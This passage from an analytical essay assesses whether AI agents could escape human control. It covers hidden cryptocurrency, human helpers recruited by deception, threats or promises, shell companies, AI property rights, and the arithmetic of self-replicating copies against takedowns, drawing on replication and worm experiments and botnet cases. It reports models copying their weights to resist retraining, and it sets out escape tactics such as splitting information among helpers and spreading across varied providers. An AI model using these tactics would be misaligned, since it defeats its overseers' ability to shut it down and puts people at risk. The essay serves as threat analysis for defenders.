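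Qu and colleagues recommend making better use of such points by having hosting companies watch for unusual patterns of automated buying, and having services check whether a customer is human where that matters. They also want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. That could work for stablecoins and money held at an exchange, but a court cannot seize funds in a wallet if nobody it can reach knows the key.

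An administrator can stop an agent by turning off the server it runs on, even if the agent has millions and nobody seizes its wallet. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness at their second level. They reply that a richer agent will already have paid for copies elsewhere, and that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but not eliminate them. Their answer holds only if new copies appear at least as fast as people remove the old ones, and each new copy needs another seller of compute who doesn't ask questions.

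An AI agent's cryptocurrency stays on the blockchain when its server is shut down. Another copy of the agent can keep spending the money if it has the wallet's key. If the key was stored only on that server, the money may become permanently unusable. The agent can guard against this by storing the key in several places, but anyone who finds the key in one of them can empty the wallet.

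## People and companies that hold property for AI systems

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that humans could do physical tasks for an AI system, such as carrying a server into a building, showing a passport at a bank or letting an electrician in. He is answering the many people who object that software without a body can't do much. He compares AIs to a huge, growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we should worry equally about both, because both could make money, recruit allies and operate machines remotely.

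Plenty of people already take instructions and payment from employers they have never met, which answers the objection in principle. But it is unclear how far an AI system could rely on such people.

### Why a human owner makes shutdown harder

Suppose one of the telephone company's agents has hidden some money and persuades a man to lease a small warehouse, fill it with servers and run a model on them. The lease, the electricity account and the servers are all in his name, so the telephone company cannot cancel any of them. The model's developer may not know that the warehouse exists. The servers therefore count as the agent's own resources in the sense defined earlier.

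The authorities could still take the servers if they had legal grounds. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a private building, and a judge will issue one only with good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. To keep the servers permanently, the government has to connect them to an offence. It is legal to buy servers, run an open-weight model, or take a computer program's advice about what to buy. Karnofsky expects that authorities could find it very hard to detect and respond to an AI headquarters that was officially human property.

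He is probably right about a site that nobody has linked to a crime. But if investigators discover that stolen refunds paid for the servers, they can use the same powers they would use against any money launderer, and they can question a man with a home address.

The man can also switch off the servers, sell them or keep the money, and the agent cannot take him to court. The agent has escaped the telephone company's control but now depends on the man's willingness to help, and how secure it is depends on his reasons for helping.

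### Five kinds of helper

| Helper | What the AI system gains | How the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|
| A paid worker who does not know the client | Errands, phone calls and signatures, with no persuasion needed | The worker leaves when the pay stops, and answers honestly if police ask |
| Someone it has deceived | Property and accounts in the name of a person who believes the business is genuine | The helper notices that nobody has ever met the boss, and reports it |
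| Someone it has threatened | Things money can't easily buy, such as a manager's approval | The victim goes to the police, or the secret comes out anyway |
| A sympathiser | Unpaid work, discretion and a willingness to take risks | The helper talks about the cause, or turns against it when somebody gets hurt |
| A partner who expects a reward | Skill, planning and long-term control of property | The partner stops believing the promise, or gets a better offer |

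Threats are risky for an AI system because they give the victim a reason to expose it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), legal scholar Krook describes an agent that wrote and published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer then told the story on his blog, which brought the agent far more attention.

The other helpers' risk of arrest depends largely on what they know. Krook explains that under English law, a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime is an "innocent agent" and is not guilty. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. But a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking questions may be guilty. The AI system itself cannot be guilty, because the law does not treat it as a person.

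A worker who does not know they are working for an AI is hard to prosecute but has no reason to keep quiet. Krook proposes making workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they did not intend a crime. That would encourage them to find out who was hiring them, but it could also punish people an AI had deceived.

More helpers let an AI system do more, but each one might expose it. If each of fifty helpers has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the operation in a given year, the operation has only about an 8 percent chance of staying hidden that year. The AI could reduce the damage by telling each helper very little, so that a defector could expose one warehouse but not the whole network. But the most useful helpers, such as those who run a company or own a building, also tend to learn the most.

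Governments can also compete for a partner's loyalty. Suppose an AI promises a man $10 million if it wins, and he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will win and keep its word. The promise is worth $2 million to him, so he would do better to accept a government's offer of immunity from prosecution and a $3 million reward for information.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best evidence about sympathisers comes from people who tried to stop OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and about 13 percent described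 depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

That was the campaign's only victory, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the movement by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had built what they liked about the model into newer ones. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

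About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters that month, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. OpenAI did not change its decision. Under its retirement schedule, developers will lose the main remaining versions on 14 January 2027.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that people will organise to defend a model, and that a company may give in if enough customers complain. A delay of a few days could matter in an emergency. But in 2025 OpenAI was replacing an old product, and it would have had much stronger reasons to hold firm if the system had been dangerous. The campaigners also thought keeping the model would be good for people, including themselves, and were not knowingly helping an AI against humans.

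Most also wanted OpenAI to keep control of the model. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Of the posts that made a demand, 42 percent asked for access to the model, and only 3.5 percent asked for its long-term preservation or for a way to use it independently, such as open weights. Wu sorted the posts with a language model and has not finished checking the results. A petition for OpenAI to release the weights had only 472 signatures by October.

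*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on users who were making their own substitutes for the model. The organisers of the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* promised guides to building them on other companies' open-weight models. These substitutes imitate GPT-4o's manner but do not contain its weights. They are harmless, but a sympathiser who ran a dangerous system at home after its developer had shut it down would be doing something similar.

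An AI system would need few such people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and even 0.1 percent of them could be several hundred thousand people. If one in 10,000 of 500,000 devoted users were willing to hide a server, the system would have 50 helpers.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* quotes an AI researcher who saw the protest as a warning, arguing that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders. But a model can gain them just because its training rewarded it for pleasing people, and a misaligned model could then use them.

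Developers can give sympathisers some of what they want without giving up control, by storing models instead of deleting them. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. A stored model does not earn money or recruit people, and its admirers have less reason to rescue it.

The case that came closest to violence was that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his companion chatbot about the plan, and it had called the idea "very wise". Krook reports that the judge considered this encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and the plan was his own, so the case is weak evidence that a chatbot could recruit people for a plan of its own.

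### Agents that hire people

Finding paid workers takes much less persuasion. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 advertisements publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker.

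One of the 99 advertisements that came through software channels offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." It received 31 applications. Seven others asked workers to phone a public library and send the results directly to a computer program. Workers could not tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all 99 of these.

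A person can use those channels too, so the researchers could not be sure how many clients were autonomous agents. Some agents were plainly running errands for their owners. One advertisement that Krook quotes begins "My human David" and asks for someone to bring David a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona.

The clients also filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places they advertised. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises about how common such activity is.

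RentAHuman shows that people will offer to work for an unknown client that may be a machine, even on dubious jobs. Some advertisements sought fraudulent accounts, and one sought someone to impersonate another person in job interviews. But a $25 errand requires much less trust than a warehouse lease. People can also intervene at the website. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, the rules flagged 52 advertisements, only one of them wrongly.

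### Truth Terminal's human managers

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the BBC called a crypto millionaire, has had more help than any agent on RentAHuman. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, created it and gave it a social media account in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an anonymous developer launched a cryptocurrency inspired by the chatbot's jokes, and admirers sent Truth Terminal some of the tokens. Truth Terminal promoted the cryptocurrency, and its market value briefly passed $1 billion.

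Ayrey manages Truth Terminal's holdings and decides what the chatbot may post. He has said that a non-profit foundation should look after the chatbot's assets until it can legally own them. This is the clearest case of people holding property for an AI system because they want it to have some. But Truth Terminal does not have its own resources as defined earlier, because its operator can spend the money or turn the chatbot off.

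Truth Terminal's fortune also depended on publicity. Andreessen and the token's buyers were taking part in an entertaining public experiment, and many of the buyers hoped to get rich. A system hiding from the authorities could not raise money this way. The case is evidence that an AI could attract a wealthy patron, but it is weaker evidence that the patron would stay loyal if the police intervened.

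### Whether an AI system can own anything

An AI system is legally somebody's property, so it cannot own property itself. A company can, because it is legally a person that may own buildings, sign contracts and sue. Xu points out that an AI system using a company or trust to hold property would still depend on humans, since companies have human directors and trusts have human beneficiaries.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might allow a limited liability company (LLC) with no humans in it. A person would set up an LLC as its only member, the legal term for an owner. They would adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which it does whatever a particular program decides. The person would then resign as a member, leaving the program in control of the company and its property without owning anything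 itself.

Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC must close after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. If a court disagreed, two LLCs might each become the other's only member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that these laws assume an LLC has members and that courts would be unlikely to read them as permitting one without any. No court appears to have tested the argument. There are also practical obstacles, since an LLC needs somebody at a physical address to receive legal papers, a bank will ask which human controls it, and a state can dissolve it for failing to file reports. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, took Bayern's idea more seriously and warned in 2018 that states have little incentive to close the gap because they compete for the fees companies pay to register.

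An empty company would be only slightly more useful to a hostile AI system than one with an obedient human director. Its main advantage is that it has no director who could resign, inform on the AI or die. In a design fiction by Hu and Fangting, an agent keeps trading after its owner dies. A standard in the fiction requires every agent to have a human owner, and one agent satisfies it with a sham owner whom nobody ever manages to meet.

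Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws do not settle Bayern's question, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. A bill introduced in 2025 by Thaddeus Claggett, a state representative in Ohio, would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as company directors or managers. It would not stop a human director from doing whatever an AI suggested, but it would ensure that a court had a human to hold responsible.

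### Whether property rights would make AIs safer

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that denying AI systems property could make them more dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider powerful AIs whose goals differ from ours. Humans might switch off or retrain such an AI at any time, so it has a reason to attack first. Humans can see this, so they have a reason to act first too. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

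Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade, and each side would lose the future benefits of trade if it attacked. A promise not to harm the AIs would not be enough, because humans would still gain by breaking it. The argument does not require AIs to be conscious or to deserve rights.

Being able to trade with humans could give an AI a reason not to attack them. Suppose an AI values defeating humanity at 1,000 and losing at zero. Trade is worth 10 to it every year, and it values each year 5 percent less than the one before. All its future trade is worth about 200, so it prefers peace as long as its chance of winning is below about 20 percent. If it couldn't trade and humans were likely to switch it off, it might attack even with a 5 percent chance of winning.

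But property can also improve the AI's chance of winning. If it used its earnings to buy data centres and its chance rose to 30 percent, attacking would be worth 300 and peace only 200. Salib and Goldstein could reply that a richer AI also trades more and has more to lose. Their proposal makes people safer if the benefits of peace grow faster than the AI's prospects in a war and endangers them if not, and nobody knows which would happen.

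Property rights would also make Karnofsky's third premise true by law. At present, the manager at the telephone company can stop an agent as soon as she becomes suspicious. If the agent owned the server it ran on, she might need to persuade a court first. A court could freeze the agent's assets, as it can a human suspect's, but the agent could keep earning money and copying itself during the legal dispute.

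One possible compromise is for human trustees to hold the money and pay it out as long as the AI behaves. People could then stop the payments quickly, but the AI would have less reason to expect to receive them. The case for paying also depends on how powerful the AI is. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs that could seriously threaten humanity. People who can still safely switch a system off have much less need to buy its cooperation.

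## Whether copies can multiply faster than they are removed

Suppose one of the telephone company's agents has rented a server under a false name and is running an open-weight model on it. After a week, the hosting company notices and closes the account. That ends the problem if this was the only copy, but if it had already set up another copy elsewhere, the second is still running and may be making a third.

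Karnofsky's fourth premise, that some copies survive every removal effort, depends on two rates. One is the rate of *self-replication*, when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The other is the *takedown rate*, the share of existing copies that defenders find and remove in a given time.

### The arithmetic of the race

Suppose each copy makes new ones at an average rate of *b* a day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of *d* a day. Starting from *n* copies, the expected number after *t* days is *n* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*). This number grows whenever *b* is larger than *d*. If *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.15, a copy makes another about every five days and lasts about a week, and the expected number doubles about every two weeks.

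But defenders may catch a lone copy before it has made another. Let *q* be the probability that a copy's whole lineage, meaning the copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out. Either defenders remove the copy first, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it copies itself first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the first case the lineage is finished. In the second there are two copies, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has probability *q*² if they are independent. So:

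*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

When the copying rate *b* is larger than the removal rate *d*, a single copy's lineage dies out with probability *q* = *d*/*b*. Otherwise *q* is 1, and the lineage is certain to die out. With *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.15, a single copy's lineage dies out 75 percent of the time. If *n* independent copies start out together, the probability that all their lineages die out is (*d*/*b*)^*n*, which is about 6 percent for ten copies at the same rates.

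After 100 days, one copy has 148 descendants on average, but in about three cases out of four it has none. In the remaining cases, it has about 590 on average.

The table keeps *b* at 0.2 and varies the takedown rate.

| Takedown rate per day | One copy's lineage dies out | Ten copies' lineages all die out | Expected number doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | One in a million | 5 days |
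| 0.10 | 50% | 0.1% | 7 days |
| 0.15 | 75% | 6% | 14 days |
| 0.19 | 95% | 60% | 69 days |
| 0.20 or more | Certain | Certain | Never |

Defenders can therefore succeed without being perfect, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Acting when there is one copy rather than ten also helps them a great deal. But the copies can take a long time to die out. If *d* were 0.25 and there were already 1,000 copies, the expected number would take about 140 days to fall to one.

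Neither rate would stay constant in practice. As copies took over the easiest machines, they would find fewer suitable ones, so *b* would fall. A growing population would attract attention, which should raise *d* unless there were too many copies for defenders to keep up with.

### One big sweep

Defenders could also try to remove every copy at once. Suppose there are 100 copies, and defenders have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so at least one copy survives about 63 percent of the time.

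A second sweep that was equally effective and independent of the first would reduce that to about 1 percent. But a copy that escaped the first sweep probably did so for a reason, such as running on a machine that nobody scans, and it would escape the second for the same reason.

A copy that survives the sweep still has to rebuild. At the earlier rates, each of the 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of escaping the sweep, and each one that escapes has a 25 percent chance of founding a lineage that lasts. The chance that at least one copy does both is about 22 percent. One good sweep followed by ordinary vigilance would therefore succeed nearly four times out of five, even though the sweep would usually miss at least one copy.

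### When copies share a weakness

These calculations assume that each copy's survival is independent of the others', which often would not be true. Suppose all 100 copies rent servers from one hosting provider, which has a 99 percent chance of working out how to recognise them and, if it does, removes them all. The expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance that any survive falls from 63 percent to 1 percent.

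Another shared weakness is the flaw that the copies use to get into new machines. If a software company fixes it and *b* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the population begins to shrink, even though defenders are removing copies no faster than before.

Copies could protect themselves by using different providers, exploiting different security flaws and even running different models. That would take time and money, and each new method would have to work, so it would probably slow their growth. A population that spread as fast as possible would tend to use the same methods everywhere, which would make it easier to destroy.

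Shared weaknesses don't help defenders much if someone can start the system again. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.15, so every lineage dies out, but someone launches a new copy once a week. The population then settles at an average of (1/7)/(*d* − *b*), or about three copies, for as long as the launches continue. With an open-weight model, the person launching them could be a criminal, a sympathiser or a curious student.

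### The first tests

In 2024, OpenAI and Google gave their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. But researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two systems built on weaker models, one of them Meta's Llama, could already replicate themselves. The test was fairly easy, since a system only had to copy its own files and start them running on a computer it could already use, which took about 30 routine steps.

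In a further study that the Fudan group published in March 2025, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 percent of the time, again with access to the target from the start, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). These studies showed that a model could install itself, but an escaped system would first need to gain access to a machine it could run on.

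*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the UK's AI Security Institute that divides the problem into 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's computers, setting up copies, and keeping them running. None of the models could do everything. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out compute but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

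The institute warned that a model able to do each step of self-replication might still fail to complete them all. If there are eight steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes all eight only 43 percent of the time.

### Breaking in and moving in

Air and colleagues, at the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, tested the parts together. They told an agent to break into a particular server with one deliberate weakness and set up a working AI model there. They counted a run as a success if the new model answered requests. The table shows some of their results.

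| Model directing the attempt | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
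| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The usually quoted success rate of 81 percent is for Opus 4.6 installing a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. Opus 4.6 used this open-weight model because it had no access to its own weights. If Opus 4.6 started a chain of copies this way, Qwen would have to make every later copy, and Qwen succeeded far less often.

The open-weight models copied themselves, and Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could do the same. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of attempts on a second server, and copies from that round succeeded in 6 percent of attempts on a third, excluding refusals. Including refusals, the success rate on the third server was about 1 percent. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It spread through machines in the United States and Finland to one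 in India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Air and colleagues conclude from this that copies could appear faster than people could remove them.

Whether copies can multiply faster than they are removed depends on how long they take to find suitable targets, which the experiment left out. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 6 percent of the time. If a copy always has a new target available, it makes about 1.4 new copies a day (*b*). If defenders find half the copies within ten days and remove each one as soon as they find it, the daily removal rate (*d*) is about 0.07, so the population grows rapidly. But if a copy needs a full day to find each suitable target, *b* is only 0.06 and the population dies out.

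In the experiment, the agent received the target's address. On the real internet, it would have to find a reachable, badly protected server with suitable chips, and few servers meet all three conditions. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. They also acknowledge that their servers had none of the protective layers a company would normally have, and that each contained a kind of login that real web applications rarely expose.

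Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking it, compared such targets to "soft jelly" (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). He sees value in the research but thinks the outcome would look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, expects that soon no one will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

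Other experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. They also said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too much hardware to spread this way.

The objection about size is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones. Qwen3.5-122B's files take up about 119 gigabytes, and a company might well notice a transfer that large. A 26-billion-parameter model can fit into 13 gigabytes, about as much data as a few hours of high-definition video. Large transfers are also normal at companies that work with AI, and those companies own many of the servers that could run a stolen model.

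### A worm that adapts

A *worm* is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days, even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months. It could not infect computers once they were patched, because its methods were fixed in advance.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested a worm without that limitation. The worm used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, to work out a separate approach to each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4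 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

If the attacker's machine counts as the first copy, the number of copies doubled roughly every 1.6 days on average. The worm probably spread faster at the start, since it had fewer machines left to infect towards the end.

Import AI (2026) puts the chance that a single attempt at copying succeeds completely at about 37 percent. But a worm can try several machines, and three independent attempts at that rate give about a 75 percent chance of at least one new copy.

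This experiment weakens the argument that defenders can rely on one repair. The worm read published warnings about three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, then exploited those flaws. Repairing one flaw would still have reduced *b*, but only until the worm found another.

But the copies were not all independent. Only machines with suitable graphics chips could run the model, so copies on other devices sent their queries to those machines. If defenders disconnected every machine that hosted the model, the remaining copies would stop generating new attacks.

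Guan and colleagues had also given the machines weaknesses, so their network is little evidence of how common such weaknesses are elsewhere. But they left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and a criminal would probably add them. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop defences sooner.

### Television boxes and handwritten notes

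The Palisade and Toronto experiments needed powerful chips, which limits where copies can run. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether copies could run on household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

Fifteen Android television boxes together ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold only a piece of the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At that speed, writing 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours.

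Criminals have hijacked such boxes before. Kimwolf, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked machines under common control), contained over two million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. But each copy would write only 0.39 tokens a second, so together they would write about 52,000. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips can write nearly eight times as many tokens a second with the far larger Kimi K2.6.

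A group of boxes is also fragile. If each box is available 95 percent of the time, all 15 are available at once only 46 percent of the time, so the group would need spares to fill in for missing boxes. Zhou and Freeman's boxes shared one local network, but hijacked boxes in different homes would have slower connections.

The researchers set up the boxes themselves. To test whether an AI system could spread without their help, they started a worm on one machine in a separate network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No smaller model completed all the steps.

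GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1, a model with only 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. Opus 4.6 did not install itself in the Palisade experiment either. So the trials showed that a capable model can spread a small one, but not that the small one could have kept spreading alone. The failures of the other small models suggest that it probably could not.

Small models did better when they could read notes left by earlier copies. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at first set up an AI model on an unfamiliar device in 45 percent of attempts. With notes on what had gone wrong before, its success rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent without further training. Being able to ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help, because the small model didn't ask useful questions.

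Because of the notes, defenders could face a rising *b* during an outbreak. The notes would also give copies a shared weakness, since a misleading note could spread along with the useful ones.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double in days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about two months to grow from one device to Kimwolf's two million. That leaves time to respond, but the worm has no central point that can be switched off. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers look for household devices sending gigabytes of data. They also suggest that better security could keep each copy from producing as many as one new copy on average. The United Kingdom has already banned weak default passwords on connected devices.

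Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Reuters notes that the tests were simplified and that the researchers removed some security measures.

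Kurtzer is right that these trials do not show a worm could spread through real homes. But the use of open machines matters less than it seems, because the trials mainly tested whether a model could get another model working on unfamiliar hardware, and many cheap devices really are badly protected. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is weaker than their measurements, because they extrapolate from past progress among small models to the end of 2026 and then assume that success in a simplified test carries over to real conditions.

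### Whether they would try without being told

In all the experiments since Palisade's, people instructed the agents to spread. Karnofsky's argument assumes hostile systems, so he asks only whether they could spread. But a worm that needs a human to launch it is misuse, which is more like ordinary crime than like AI systems acting against humans.

The evidence on whether models try to replicate unprompted is mixed. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although its measure of models' ability to self-replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5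 percent for a version without that training. In another study, over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a group of servers.

These attempts depended on unusual situations that researchers had created. They show that a model can try to spread without being told to, but they are poor evidence of how often a model would try in ordinary work.

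Some companies have nevertheless given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a list for further research, so self-replication no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Two botnets that police attacked

The experiments measured copying much more than removal. Botnets provide better evidence about removal, because police and security companies have been trying to get rid of them for two decades.

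The Emotet malware infected computers through email, and its operators rented out access to other criminals. When police seized its servers in January 2021, they gained a way to reach the infected machines. German police used it to send an update that would delete Emotet on 25 April. Defenders rarely remove malware this completely, yet Emotet returned in November. Its operators still had the program and reinstalled it through machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot, rather than regrowing it from copies the police had missed.

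GameOver Zeus looked harder to stop because the computers it infected passed instructions to one another, so police had no central server to seize. It stole banking passwords from between 500,000 and a million infected computers. In June 2014 the FBI, police forces in other countries and several security companies took over its communication channels all at once and redirected the infected computers to servers they controlled. The United States also charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was never arrested. Someone released a new version within weeks, but it did not grow as large as the original.

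Emotet, the more centralised botnet, came back, while the one without a centre did not. Recovery in both cases depended on whether people who had the program, and enough machines to put it on, were willing to start again. In the terms of the model above, Emotet recovered through new launches, not because *b* exceeded *d*.

The authorities defeated the GameOver Zeus malware without cleaning every infected computer. In July 2014, the U.S. Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control, although the number infected had fallen by only 31 percent. The program was still on most of the machines but no longer received commands.

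This is less reassuring when applied to AI. An ordinary botnet program does nothing useful without its operators, so defenders can cut it off and clean up later. An AI agent that calls a model on somebody else's server has a similar weakness. But a copy that has its own weights and aims could keep operating after losing contact with all the others, and might set up new copies. Each surviving copy would be in the same position as Emotet's operators, who still had the program and needed only machines to install it on.

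AI copies would be harder to hide than Emotet, which was small enough to run unnoticed on almost any office computer. A capable model needs expensive chips and keeps them busy, so the owner may notice a slow server or a higher electricity bill.

### Amodei's warning

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet by building a botnet that defenders could not easily remove (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave the warning in an essay calling for AI development to slow down, and drew on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

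Security experts disagreed with Amodei and with each other. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not explained how it would come about. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She would first like to know what "take over" means in practice.

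Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. ABC News recalls a precedent for his point about suppliers. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices worldwide, without any attacker. The internet is varied, as Dhamani describes, but many organisations depend on the same few programs.

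Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that a swarm of AI agents needs compute, and that this gives defenders "a clear leash" they have never had on a botnet. An ordinary botnet costs little to run. If a swarm uses a commercial provider's model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, the attacker has to pay for hardware.

The Toronto worm partly answers Lee, because it ran its model on machines it had broken into, so the attacker paid nothing for each new copy. But the constraint Lee describes still limits how far such a worm can spread. It can run its model only on machines with suitable chips, or very slowly on devices like the television boxes. An outbreak large enough to take over the internet would need both kinds of machine, and no experiment has come near that scale.

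The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast could still come true. It describes far more than Karnofsky's fourth premise requires. A few hundred copies that nobody could eliminate would satisfy the premise, even if they didn't control the internet and most of its users never noticed them.

In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026), Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms, believes AI companies have built a tool that could take down the internet, and modern life with it. But she doubts the stories of extinction because they begin with people trusting obedient, reliable agents with money, power grids and weapons. Real agents keep breaking into things and making mistakes, which gives people reasons not to hand over that control.

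Her objection applies mainly to Karnofsky's first case, in which AIs behave well while the world comes to depend on them. In his second case, the copies start with little and have to take or earn what they need. If the internet were damaged, defenders would find it harder to coordinate, but these copies would lose the network they use to reach new machines, sell their work and stay in touch with one another.

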